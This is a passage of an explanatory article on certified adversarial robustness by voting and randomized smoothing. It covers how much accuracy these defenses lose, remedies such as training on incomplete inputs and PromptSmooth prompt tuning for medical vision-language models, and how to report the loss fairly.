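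To certify against one corrupted stream out of three, a vote over single streams needs all three answers to be right, so certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy on the weakest stream. If the models did as well with the other streams blank as they did here, the ceiling on certified accuracy would average 36.4%. A base model that recognized objects as well as people do would get all three streams right on at least 82% of the recorded clips, even if its errors never fell on the same clip. On this task, most of the loss would therefore come from the base model and could in principle be recovered.

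These figures probably understate what a voting model could achieve, because voting blanks the missing streams while the benchmark fills them with misleading material. Some models also declined to answer when one true stream was left, an option a designer could remove. Google's Gemini 2.0 declined 44% of the time, compared with about 1% for people.

The answer choices, however, make the task easier. When two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model were also tested without them, accuracy averaged about 66% with three true streams and about 6% with one. All ten models date from about 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may use sound better.

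### Ways to recover accuracy

Of the remedies with published figures, the most effective is to train the base model on incomplete inputs. In Chumachenko and colleagues' emotion experiment, this raised accuracy on video alone by 50 points and also improved accuracy on complete clips. Wang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy they gained by training on their partial copies.

Using a vision transformer can also help, because it processes an image as a sequence of square patches and can skip the blank ones. It can skip very few when the kept pixels are scattered. In the road experiment, each copy keeps 9,000 of the photograph's 465,750 pixels, so a patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains about five kept pixels on average, and fewer than one patch in 100 is completely blank. If each copy instead kept 20 of 1,035 whole tiles, the transformer could skip about 98% of the photograph and process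 the rest intact. Each run would take less computation but might not be more accurate.

When retraining a large network is too expensive, a developer can adjust its prompts instead. Medical vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with a short sentence for each possible class. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) freezes the network and learns a few tokens of that sentence from 16 labelled images per class, with Gaussian noise added to the images. The certificate covers only small changes to the image, since the developer writes the sentences.

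The method was tested on photographs of colon tissue in nine classes. For each certified radius, the table gives the smoothed model's clean accuracy, then its certified accuracy.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sentences | 56.6% / 38.2% | 28.9% / 17.6% | 11.0% / 11.0% |
| Prompts learned from clean images | 71.6% / 56.0% | 22.0% / 14.2% | 11.0% / 11.0% |
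| Prompts learned from noisy images | 81.2% / 67.6% | 75.6% / 35.6% | 50.4% / 17.6% |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 53.0% / 49.0% | 53.0% / 34.0% | 53.0% / 16.0% |

At the smallest radius, clean accuracy is about 25 points higher with prompts trained on noisy images than with handwritten sentences. Prompts trained on clean images provide 15 of these points, so more than half the gain comes from fitting the model to the task. Under heavier noise, only the prompts trained on noisy images still work. Accuracy with handwritten sentences falls to 11%, the same as guessing among nine classes.

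At the two larger radii, the learned prompts' certified accuracy is only one or two points higher than the diffusion denoiser's. Their advantages there are speed and, at a radius of 0.75, higher clean accuracy. They took 40 seconds to train and about two seconds to certify an image, while the denoiser took nearly five minutes per image. On a two-class task of detecting COVID in chest X-rays, the learned prompts reached 66.8% clean accuracy at best, hardly more than the 66.4% of an older denoising method.

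Hussein and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy when they also readjust the prompts for each test image so that the model's predictions on noisy copies of that image agree. On the colon images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75 rises from 35.6% to 73.2%. The higher figures shouldn't count as certified, because the smoothing theorem assumes that the same base model labels the copies before and after the attack. If the prompts depend on the image, attacking the image changes the prompts and therefore the base model, which the proof doesn't cover. Making the predictions agree also raises the vote share used to calculate the radius.

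A follow-up, *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025), starts from the finding that text prompts alone perform poorly under heavy noise. It tunes image and text prompts together on a few examples and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods. Its variant for tasks without labelled examples adapts the image side of the network to each test image, so the same objection applies.

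### Reporting the loss

A fair report gives the accuracy of the undefended network, the accuracy of the voting model, and the certified accuracy at each budget, all on the same test inputs. The undefended network should be the one the developer would otherwise deploy, trained in the ordinary way. A base model trained on fragments may do worse on complete inputs, so using it as the reference could understate the loss.

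None of the papers above fully measures this loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave out the undefended accuracy. Delattre and colleagues measure smoothed accuracy only on examples that the undefended filter classified correctly. Levine and Feizi compare their ImageNet results on 400 random photographs with an accuracy of 76.15% published elsewhere. For a sample of that size, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way, a third of the loss they measured.

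Hussein and colleagues usefully report clean accuracy next to every certified figure, but they choose the best noise level separately for each radius, so no single model achieves a whole row of their table. An operator has to deploy one noise level or one kept count, so a report should also give results for one fixed setting across all budgets.

Testing both models on the same inputs also makes the estimate of the loss more precise. Suppose an undefended network classifies 197 of 240 clips correctly and the voting model 173, a loss of ten points. If each model were tested on a separate set of 240 clips, the 95% margin of error would be about 7.5 points. With the same clips, the tester can count those that only one model classifies correctly. If only the undefended network is right on 30 clips and only the voting model is right on six, the margin would be about 4.7 points.

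An operator can use all three figures to judge whether the defense is worth the lost accuracy. Suppose the undefended network is right on 82% of inputs, the voting model is right on 72%, and 40% are certified correct at the relevant budget. In the worst case, where every attack on the undefended network succeeds, the voting model is certain to make fewer errors overall if attackers tamper with more than 20% of inputs.

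If attackers tamper with one in 100 inputs, then among 10,000 inputs the voting model makes 990 extra errors on the unattacked ones and is guaranteed to prevent 40 errors on the attacked ones. The guarantee alone justifies the defense only if an error caused by an attacker does at least about 25 times as much harm as an ordinary one.
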